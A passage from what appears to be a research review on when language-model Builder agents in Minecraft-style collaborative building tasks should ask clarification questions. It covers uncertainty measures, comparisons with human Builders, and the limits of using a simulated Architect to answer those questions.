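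A model trained on people's questions learns what confused those people. The calculation for the row of four depends instead on how likely the Builder's own guess is to be right. Naszádi and colleagues therefore trained ten small language models only on instructions that people had carried out, averaged their predictions and measured how uncertain the combined Builder was. One of their measures was entropy:

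entropy = −sum of (p × log₂ p)

The entropy is 1 bit when two colours are equally likely, and 0.47 bits when one of the two is 90 per cent likely. The researchers expected higher entropy for the instructions that human Builders had asked about.

The values were only slightly higher for the questioned instructions. Given a random pair of instructions, one questioned and one clear, a measure no better than chance would rank the questioned one as more uncertain 50 per cent of the time. The researchers' best measure did so 63 per cent of the time in IGLU's games and 65 per cent in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. *Asking the Right Question at the Right Time*, by Testoni and Fernández, likewise found that a model's uncertainty in a drawing task did not match when people asked questions.

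Naszádi and colleagues took clear IGLU instructions and removed the colour, removed the number of blocks, or changed the colour of a block the instruction referred to. On the best measure for each change, the Builder's uncertainty rose in 95, 88 and 83 per cent of the pairs, respectively. But uncertainty also rose as the conversation and the structure grew, even where the Builder's accuracy stayed level. A fixed uncertainty threshold for asking would therefore make the Builder ask too little early in a game and too much later on.

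High uncertainty is not always a reason to ask, either. If an Architect wants a red block anywhere on the ground, a Builder may be unsure which of 121 cells to choose, but asking would not help because every cell is correct. Expected regret would be zero, while entropy would be close to 7 bits.

These edited pairs would also have been a good test of how much an answer improves the building, because the original instruction gives the colour that the unclear version leaves out. Naszádi and colleagues could have compared the Builder's F1 scores on the two versions, but they report building scores only for clear instructions.

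Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, gave newer language models about 100 dialogues from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. In 16 places, a phrase such as "the red end" could refer to more than one thing in the scene. The human Builders never asked about these phrases directly, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question about five of them. The researchers had instructed the models that they "MUST include a question" if anything was potentially unclear, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often the models would ask unprompted.

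In one game, the Architect asked for "the same thing on the other side". The human Builder went ahead and later had to make extensive changes. A language model that read the same dialogue asked whether the blocks should be mirrored, a question that might have prevented those changes. But nobody answered the models' questions, and Madge and colleagues note that they did not measure whether asking was useful.

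Human Builders often acted first and then asked "like that?" Shi, Feng and Lipani counted 1,021 such requests for feedback, nearly as many as the 1,166 requests for clarification. This can be sensible when the Architect is watching and blocks are easy to move, because a wrong guess then only takes time to repair. If repairing the row carries a penalty of 0.2 and both colours are equally likely, the expected penalty for guessing is 0.1. A Builder should then ask in advance if the penalty for that question is less than 0.1 higher than for asking "like that?" afterwards.

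### What a simulated Architect can stand in for

A program with access to the target can supply any fact recorded in it, such as the colour of a row, the height of a tower or the position of a block. It can answer thousands of questions cheaply and give every agent the same reply to the same question. Such answers are enough to test whether a Builder finds the missing detail and uses it correctly, as long as the target is what the writer wanted.

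If a writer described a row of four blocks but ran out of time after placing three, the simulated Architect will answer "three" when asked how many the row needs. A Builder that asks will then match the target but not the writer's intention. In other cases, the writer may not mind which colour the blocks are. A person could reply "any colour", but the program will answer "blue" because the target is blue, and the question will appear to have been worth asking.

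People also have to understand the question and put the answer into words. In Build What I Mean, a language model acts as the Architect and answers the questions, and *When Contextual Inference Fails* describes its answers as consistently correct and brief, such as "3 blocks" or "Yellow". According to *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction*, this Architect sees only the target's coordinates and not the instruction, so the agent names the colour of the stack it is asking about. A person who had just written the instruction would usually know which stack the Builder meant, but might reply "same as before", which the Builder would then have to interpret.

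Mehta and colleagues tried to allow for varied wording by having ChatGPT rewrite their region sentences. ChatGPT then identified the correct region for 81 to 95 per cent of the new sentences, depending on the region. The researchers did not pass these results to the Builder, so the effect on its buildings is unknown.

Recorded human replies avoid some of these problems. Naszádi and colleagues counted 83 clarification questions in the IGLU games they used. A researcher could give a Builder each unclear instruction with and without the Architect's recorded reply and compare the buildings. This would test answers in people's own words, but only to questions that people had asked, so a Builder that asked something else would still need someone to answer it.

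Researchers also cannot use a simulated Architect to measure how much a question burdens the person answering. They must choose a penalty for each question, and if they set it to zero, a Builder could ask about each of the 1,089 cells in turn and copy the target without reading the instruction.
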